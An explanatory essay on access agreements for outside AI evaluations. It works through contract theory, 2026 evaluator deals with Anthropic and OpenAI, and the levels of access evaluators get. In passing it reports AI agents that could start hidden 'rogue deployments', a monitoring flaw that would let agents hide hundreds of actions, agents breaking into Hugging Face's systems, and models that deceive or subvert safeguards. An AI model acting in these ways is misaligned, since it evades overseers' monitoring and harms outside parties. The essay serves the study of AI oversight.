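# Contracts for audit and evaluation access when the results are not yet known

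## The parties, the agreement and who knows what at each stage

Firms, laboratories and states own many things that outsiders cannot see into, such as account books, chemical plants, trial data and the inner workings of software. Outsiders still have to decide whether to buy the shares, live near the plant or use the software. An audit or evaluation can help them decide by having someone from outside inspect these things and report on them. The two sides first have to agree on what the inspector may see and for how long, who pays, and who decides whether the findings become public.

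The *owner* is the party whose system, books or premises are examined. The *evaluator* is the outside party that examines them, such as an accountancy firm, a rating agency or a testing institute. The *audience* is everyone who acts on the findings without seeing the evidence, such as customers, investors, regulators and the public. The owner and evaluator sign an *access agreement*, a contract that sets what the evaluator may see, do, keep and publish. The audience usually does not sign it and often cannot read it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers who grant deep access mostly do so through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. The practice in AI is young and still changing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest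 developers, promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories.

### Why an owner lets anyone in

An owner often has to bear the cost of what outsiders don't know. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, show this for a founder who sells part of a firm and keeps running it. The founder now bears only part of the cost of each perk he grants himself, so he takes more of them. Buyers foresee this and offer less for the shares. If he gives them the right to monitor him, they expect fewer perks and pay more. In a competitive share market he receives the whole gain, net of the cost of monitoring, so he accepts monitoring voluntarily. Jensen and Meckling count a contractual promise of an outside audit among "bonding costs", money the founder spends to guarantee his own conduct. In their model the founder bears these costs whoever pays them initially,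 because the share price adjusts.

All of this depends on buyers marking down what they cannot see. Britain's switch from mandatory to voluntary audits for private companies provided a test. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, studied companies that were audited under both regimes. These companies received the same assurance as before, but could now show that they wanted it. Their credit ratings rose, while companies that dropped the audit were downgraded. The downgrades reflect both the loss of the audit and what dropping it revealed about the company. Audit fees also differed between the two groups. Lennox, in *Voluntary vs Mandatory Audits*, reports that the 3,440 companies that kept the audit in 2004 had paid £5,680 on average the year before. The companies that opted out had paid significantly less, even after he allowed for size and other influences on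 fees. He concludes that they had been buying as little auditing as the law permitted.

An owner can also be quite sure of its own quality and still need a stranger to vouch for it. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021)

 describes models by Gill and Sgroi in which the owner knows whether its product is good and hires a certifier because its own word carries no weight. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues list more practical returns: flaws caught before they turn into costly incidents, customers and agencies that stop hesitating, evidence for use in court, an edge in procurement. Against these the owner has to set some costs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) names the strain on the developer's own staff and the chance, which it rates as unlikely, that an evaluator leaks proprietary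 information.

When the people worried about a company cannot influence it as investors, such as those who live downwind of a factory but don't buy its shares, a government can penalize the company for refusing evaluation or make a verified result useful to it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American laws that take each approach. Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Connecticut has a pilot scheme under which a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. California's new framework licenses evaluators but lets developers turn them away.

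### Three kinds of ignorance

Before signing, the owner may already know something that the evaluator does not. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, calls this *hidden information*, where one party has observed something that the other has not and acts on it. In his example, some life insurance applicants know that they are likely to die young. The company cannot tell them from the rest, so if it charges everyone the same premium, high-risk applicants buy more cover and low-risk applicants buy less. An owner whose engineers have already seen the system fail is in the same position as the high-risk applicants.

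Often, though, the owner does not know either. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal testing falls short partly because developers have limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. They point to safety problems that government testers in Britain and the United States found before release and developers then fixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that disclosure rules are limited because a developer can usefully reveal only what it knows. Bargaining is easier when neither side knows the results, because both face the same odds.

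Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, sorts these situations by whether the parties sign before or after one of them learns something the other does not know. A worker who knows his ability when he applies for a job poses a different problem from one who discovers it only after he starts, because the second worker had no such advantage when he signed. An evaluation resembles the second case, with the important difference that the owner and evaluator normally learn the result together, while the audience still does not know it.

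After signing, each side can also act in ways the other cannot observe. Arrow calls this *hidden action* and gives the example of a physician, whose patient cannot check whether the treatment was as diligent as it could have been. Similarly, an evaluator's clean report after three weeks of probing can look the same as one after an afternoon. Owners can also hide their actions, such as by handing over a more polished version of the system than the one they sell.

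The usual remedy for hidden action is to pay by outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through a case in which an agent chooses among actions that cost him 0, 1 and 2, and costlier actions make the best outcome more likely. The principal, who hires him, sees only the outcome. She pays 3 for the best one and nothing otherwise, which is just enough to make the costliest action worth his while. This works badly for evaluators, because the right outcome of an evaluation is whatever is true, and a bonus for either clean reports or flaws encourages the evaluator to report that result whether or not it is true.

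A contract term may be unenforceable even if it depends on a fact that both signatories can see. Rasmusen points out that a court can enforce only the contingencies it can observe, and that in practice no court will enforce a promise to pay a barber more for an "especially good" haircut. A clause that obliges the evaluator to publish "serious" flaws has the same weakness, but a court could enforce a date for the report.

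### The order of events

The agreement runs through five stages, and the room for fixing terms narrows along the way.

| Stage | What happens | Who knows whether the system is sound | Terms still open to the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Owner and evaluator agree to go ahead | Nobody, or the owner alone | All: access, method, payment, confidentiality, publication, the right to leave |
| Access | The evaluator enters, spends effort and runs tests | As at signing, with hints | Extra time or material, changes of method, payment, publication |
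| Result | The tests give an answer | Owner and evaluator | Payment, publication, retesting after a repair |
| Decision on publication | The findings go out in full, in part or not at all | The audience too, if it gets the findings | Wording, removal of confidential material, the owner's reply |
| Next deal | Each side decides whether to work with the other again | As after publication | Everything, for the next round |

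The parties must agree on access terms early because the evaluator cannot start without them, but payment and publication terms can wait. *Early terms* are those the parties fix before they know the result, and *deferred terms* are those they leave until they know it. Whether it is better to defer a term depends on how each side's bargaining position changes in between. According to Arrow, one reason parties leave gaps is that it takes effort to write a detailed contract, to understand it, and later to work out which clause applies.

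If the parties settle any term early, it should be the test of what counts as a flaw, because once the result is in, each side knows which definition suits it. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to record a plan before testing begins, stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs, and to document and justify any later change. Its report would then separate the tests it planned from those it added along the way. This lets the evaluator investigate unexpected findings without letting anyone quietly change the standard for passing.

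### A worked example

Suppose a system is sound with probability 0.8 and flawed with probability 0.2, and neither its owner nor the evaluator knows which. Publishing a clean result is worth 2 to the owner. Publishing a flaw costs the owner 6 and is worth 10 to the evaluator and those it serves, who can then protect themselves. The evaluation costs the evaluator 1. The test always gives the right answer, no fee changes hands, and both sides get zero if they do not sign. Only the proportions matter, so the units could be millions of dollars.

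Take the simplest agreement, under which the evaluator publishes everything:

- Owner: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 − 1.2 = **0.4**
- Evaluator: 0.2 × 10 − 1 = **1**
- Together: **1.4**

Both parties sign, and each meets its *participation condition*, the requirement that a party expects to do at least as well by signing as by refusing. Rasmusen writes this as an inequality in which the expected payoff from the contract is at least as large as the payoff from the best alternative. Here the payoff from the alternative is zero, and a law that penalised refusal would push it below zero for the owner.

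For simplicity, the example counts the audience's benefit as the evaluator's own, which suits a public institute better than a firm that lives on fees. It also leaves out what the owner saves by repairing a flaw before it does damage, so it somewhat understates the owner's payoff.

If the system is sound with probability *p*, the owner expects to gain 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 6, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.75. The evaluator expects to gain 10(1 − *p*) − 1, or 9 − 10*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.9. Without a payment, then, the two sign only when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.9. Their joint gain is 3 − 2*p*, which is positive at every value of *p*, so outside that range a payment can make signing worthwhile for both. At 0.95 the evaluator expects to lose 0.5 and the owner to gain 1.6, so any fee between those amounts paid by the owner satisfies both. At 0.7 the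 owner expects to lose 0.4, so the evaluator would have to pay the owner more than that, or refusal would have to cost the owner more than 0.4.

If the owner instead knows before signing whether the system is sound, its choice depends on what it knows. If the system is sound, it expects 2 and signs. If the system is flawed, it expects −6 and refuses, unless the penalty for refusing is greater than 6. Without such a penalty, the evaluator sees only sound systems, spends 1 each time and finds nothing. Partial knowledge can do similar harm, because one worrying internal test that lowers the owner's confidence that the system is sound from 0.8 to 0.7 is enough to make it refuse.

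This is why it matters when the parties sign. An owner that does not yet know its type can rationally accept full publication, but might refuse it after learning its type. *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* argues similarly that, under some conditions, requiring everyone to buy full insurance leaves everyone better off, judged before people learn how risky they are.

The owner might also regret having accepted. One time in five the tests find a flaw, and the owner that signed for an expected gain of 0.4 then faces a certain loss of 6. It would accept any smaller loss to keep the report private. An owner can therefore get the expected gain of 0.4 only if it can make a *commitment*, a promise it cannot profitably break when the time comes.

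## What recent AI evaluation agreements say

AI developers made no such commitment when outsiders first tested their most capable models. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR later explained that it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the two companies what it found, and that nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. OpenAI did not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), which can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. It also never gave them the version it later released. METR asks people not to say that it "audited" either model.

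By 2025, evaluators could publish their results if the model's owner agreed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of the contracts that outside testers sign. Testers may use their results for non-commercial research and teaching, but OpenAI has to approve the text in writing before they publish. The contract also defines OpenAI's confidential information to include every model that the public cannot yet use, the model's outputs, and anything the tester creates or discovers by using it. This definition applies as of the date the tester proposes to publish, so the restriction lasts until OpenAI releases the model. The terms of the contract are confidential too, which is one reason the public seldom sees them.

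OpenAI says in the same post that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists several reports that evaluators published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5. It offers all its testers money or free use of its models, and this payment never depends on the result. That avoids the distortion that a bonus for clean reports or for finding flaws would cause.

### A joint report without a veto

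Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted looser terms in early 2026 for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start one on a small scale, but could not make it hard to stop.

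Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also gave METR non-public facts about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the joint public report, which no company had the right to approve. The companies saw a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

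Two other terms protected the companies. One was a *silent exit*, the owner's right to leave an evaluation without public notice. A company could use it at any time until it approved the first disclosure, so it could read METR's private report and then withdraw. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether any others left. In the worked example, an owner who can leave unnoticed after the test finds a flaw has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 instead of 0.4, if the audience reads nothing into its absence. The evaluator still spends 1 and never gets to publish a flaw, so it expects to lose 1. METR accepted the term partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it told readers about the term.

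The other was a *redaction right*, the owner's right to have confidential material removed from a report. Companies could remove or anonymize any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

The next agreements allowed *embedded assessments*, in which outside staff work inside the premises and systems of the company being assessed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one at an AI developer to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, to find weak points. OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another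 safety nonprofit. Under the terms reported in the Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could cut sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to reveal the cuts. Although they had seen more of OpenAI's inner workings than METR did in the spring, they were allowed to say less about them. One of the flaws they found would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

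### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals followed. Charnock and colleagues report that he considered them key to checking that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by also promising evaluators "employee-like access". Two months before these pledges, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood also investigated that incident on site.

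The two companies also made promises about publication. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence" days later. Neither promise settled who would decide whether a finding contained a trade secret.

OpenAI added some detail that month, setting out four areas for testing and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them. Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but the contract then has to set its length. OpenAI also wanted the parties to agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

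Anthropic chose Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation before settling the terms. Its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), names Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as the firm that will lead the work, and states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

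Evaluators have also published their own conditions. In September they issued a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for such work. An evaluator can use it even where an owner has granted less than the evaluator would like, by recording the conditions it worked under so that readers can judge them.

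Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, recommend terms that go beyond any agreement signed so far. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and owners to give a reason whenever they refuse a request. Assessments would run continuously, so that evaluators could follow changes and test whether repairs work, and detailed public reports would appear at least every quarter. The summer exercise at OpenAI, by contrast, ended before anyone outside had checked the repairs.

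### The October negotiations

For some weeks after the pledges, the companies asked for much more control than their pledges allowed. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

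Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed at least part of the description. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

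A person who knew of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. One example is the amount of computing power behind a model, which helps outsiders estimate how capable its successors may be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic gives this as a reason to have evaluators, who can see the sensitive information and give the public their conclusions and the evidence they are able to share. But Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argued to Reuters that without agreed standards, the laboratories control the access evaluators need and so have leverage over what evaluators report.

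By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. A Reuters report on NDTV describes the access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the removed material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

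Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators:

- At the first, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report on this basis.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and they can challenge its redactions in public.
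- At the third, METR's, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore negotiates its future rights after Anthropic has read its findings, which gives SecureBio a reason to be careful about what it writes. Anthropic's more innocent explanation is that new evaluators still have to learn how its models work, and a mistaken report could do real damage. Both effects can occur together, and the tiers cannot separate them.

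### OpenAI's four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assignments differ a good deal, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for scoping, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims that OpenAI wants to be able to make, such as that its models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests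 that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults in its models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct faults, but will also publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published account of terms among the 2026 agreements. The table compares these terms with those of the other agreements.

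| Clause | What the parties agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | Anthropic and METR: roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see. OpenAI and Apollo: agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI and METR: one training run. | Transluce may ask for more as it goes, and OpenAI decides. OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment. |
| Staff approval | OpenAI and Transluce: OpenAI approves each embedded researcher and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. | Which researchers pass. |
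| Talks with employees | Anthropic and METR: Anthropic encourages staff to share information. OpenAI and Apollo: OpenAI chooses the employees, and Apollo can suggest names. | Whether OpenAI will confirm what an employee has said. |
| Payment | OpenAI and Transluce: no fee. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. | How to fund embedded work in the long run. |
| Redaction | Anthropic and METR: narrow categories, and METR can object in public. OpenAI and Apollo: confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. | Which passages to cut, once the company has read the draft. |
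| Right to publish | Anthropic and METR: no veto. Anthropic and SecureBio: Anthropic must approve. OpenAI and Transluce: Transluce controls the text but can publish no results on internal-only models. | Whether SecureBio gets wider rights after its review. |
| Exit | METR's spring pilot: silent exit until a company approved its first disclosure. OpenAI's pilots: Transluce's work ends after six weeks, Apollo's after four months. | The details of a longer Transluce assessment in early 2027. |
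| Disputes | OpenAI and Transluce: first the company contact, then executives and a committee of the board. Anthropic and METR: METR can take a quarrel over redactions to the public. | How each dispute ends. |

In most rows, the parties set a standard early and left applying it until later. For instance, they agreed that OpenAI can redact confidential material, but OpenAI decides whether a paragraph is confidential after reading it. OpenAI cannot cut a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but it can cut the confidential evidence that such findings often rest on. Apollo's report could then state a conclusion without showing the reader why it is true. Apollo can at least explain how a cut affects its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer.

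Transluce can't force OpenAI to grant further access. To protect itself, it will publicly report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected the conclusions. It will also document its working conditions according to the AEF-1 standard.

#### What employees say

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, so the rules for talking to them matter as much as the list of documents. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorized. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unauthorized employee therefore cannot discuss a concern about OpenAI with Apollo unless OpenAI knows about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet authorized.

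Apollo's terms, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, also bar it from publishing information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable in some respects, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But OpenAI decides whether to attest when it already knows what the employee said and how it would look in print. If it refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report the remark, so readers have to guess what OpenAI declined to confirm.

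#### Models that never leave the building

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about the results on such models. Its public report will cover only released models, and the full, unredacted findings will go to the board's committee.

This hides from the public much of what embedding was meant to reveal. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments largely because the risks of frontier AI depend on how developers use their models internally, which outside testers of public versions cannot see. The ban is also stricter than the terms OpenAI accepted in the spring, which let METR publish conclusions about agents inside the company as long as OpenAI approved the non-public facts. The ban is presumably there because competitors could learn something from the results on an unreleased model. However, a ban on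 publishing details would address the same concern and still let Transluce tell the public whether the internal model deceived its testers more often than the released one.

#### The route to the board

Transluce first raises disagreements over access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees the company independently. Transluce can also approach this committee directly when the earlier steps do not settle the matter. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same step for serious concerns, followed by escalation to a government body if a company's own governance fails to resolve them.

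The committee receives the unredacted report, so it can check OpenAI's redactions against the original, which the public cannot do. This is a safeguard if executives want to hide something from the board. It helps much less when the board and executives agree, because the committee is part of OpenAI and outside readers see neither its deliberations nor the redacted material.

### How the signed terms compare with the pledges

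Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. METR gets access similar to an employee's, apart from the three excluded categories, and controls its findings. The rest of the program is further from his promise, because SecureBio still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements are further from Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", but adds that it will see internal information that outside evaluators generally have not had. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected, in comments to NPR, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. None of them can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly be an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote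 that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed, which would have surveyed misalignment (cases where models act against their developers' intentions) across the company's models. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but judged the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

A broader objection is that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was Amodei's main reason for embedding evaluators. Thezvi makes this point but welcomes the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, goes further and denies that the assessments are independent. It argues that in many cases OpenAI approves the researchers and chooses the employees they meet, and that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms. OpenAI's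 power to choose its assessors raises a separate concern about Goodfire, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns to help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the program as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement it signed in September. The Accord calls for independent assessment but does not prescribe how to do it, so these agreements can satisfy the Accord and still fall short of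 what Altman promised.

The follow-up assessments will test that answer better than the pilots. OpenAI and Transluce plan one of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover more models and include information on how test results influence release decisions, but they have not fixed the details. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo also calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights. The parties have put off agreeing the clauses that matter most for the pledge until after the first results. If the pilots embarrass OpenAI, it can offer less next time without breaking any contract.

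Even a short pilot can carry risks for the owner that have little to do with trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear that an embedded assessment will uncover improprieties and expose them to lawsuits. Around the time of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in such a case. Under the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025, a tester may disclose what a court orders, but must try to limit the disclosure and must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

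### The dismissal of three researchers

Within weeks of Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers who had worked with outside groups. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. The three deny this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

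Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says the company was still writing its policies during it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press. This is one side's account and does not establish what OpenAI knew or believed when it dismissed them.

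The three asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside auditors less access. After the November announcement, they called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access the week he left, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access. OpenAI can reply that a short pledge still needs a contract, and that somebody has to decide who may take which information out of the building.

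In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also urge developers not to adopt designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The agreement with Anthropic does not let METR see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so METR would have to infer such a change from how the models behave or rely on the company to disclose it.

Whichever account is right, the dispute matters for the clauses on employees. OpenAI's agreements now give some staff permission to talk to assessors, but the three researchers had also believed they had permission. The researchers ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Until it does, employees on the approved list have to judge for themselves how much they can safely say.

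## How much access to grant, and when to use it

When an owner lets an evaluator in, the owner cannot see what the evaluator takes away in notes or memory, and the evaluator cannot see whether the system it tested is the one customers will get. Each could reassure the other by showing more, but often one side needs to see what the other most wants to hide. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of *mutual privacy*. It defines the problem using two sets of information for each side, a private set that the side wants to keep from the other and a required set that it needs from the other for the evaluation. There is a privacy problem if one side's private set overlaps with the other's required set, and the problem is mutual if this happens in both directions.

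An AI developer keeps a lot of information private, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), its architecture, the training methods and data, and details of safety measures that would help people get around them. An evaluator needs some of this information to interpret its results. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. This looks like impressive reasoning, but the training data may have contained many such drawings.

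Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions. If a developer records the questions, it can train its next model on them, and the test no longer measures much. Outside tests commonly run on the developer's servers, so the developer could record everything. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but it is unclear how an evaluator could verify this. When OpenAI's o3 model was tested on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, the evaluators used only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones. But the developer also has a legitimate reason to watch, because it needs to know that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and handles secrets safely, and watching closely enough to know this can reveal the tests.

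Volkswagen showed that an owner who knows a test in detail can cheat on it. Its software detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. An AI developer could cheat more simply, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could give the evaluator one version and its customers another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. The evaluator could then compare identifiers, although it would still have to trust the developer to attach them honestly.

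Keeping the tests secret prevents the model's owner from helping to improve them. After an outside evaluation in 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the owner often knows best how to test its own model, but would rather have the owner pass on what it knows than watch the evaluator work. The evaluator may then waste time rediscovering things, but they think its independence is worth it.

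### How deep the access goes

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the owner explains | Time | When it might suit |
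|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| 2 | Train the model further on the evaluator's data, and see the probability of each word it produces | How the owner ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
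| 3 | Inspect and change the model's internal state as it works | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had at most a week of access. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

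Each higher level also reveals more about the model. The word probabilities at level 2 let an evaluator measure performance with fewer runs, but a skilled evaluator can also use them to work out the size of the model's internal layers. At level 3, an evaluator might reconstruct some of the weights unless the owner keeps the model on its own servers. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried level 3 on a proprietary model.

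More access does not always make for a much better audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far inside the audited model these networks could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They tried this on three tasks:

- Estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditing network was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap between two averages is visible in the outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them.
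- Catching a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different one. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than a coin flip, however many queries it made. Seeing further inside raised its score from 0.5 to about 0.7 on average, where 1 is perfect.
- Detecting lies by a language model. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, at 0.90. Having both raised the score to 0.98.

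These results suggest that the parties should agree on the question the audit must answer before they agree on the depth of access. An owner's offer of thousands of extra queries instead of internal access is fair to someone auditing for discrimination, but not to someone who suspects the owner of swapping answers. *Expanding External Access* also warns that some hidden faults are very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

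The numbers may not carry over to real audits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and better auditing methods might do more with the same access. The lie detectors also scored only 0.67 on average on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and deeper access sometimes made them do worse.

### When an inspection reveals too much

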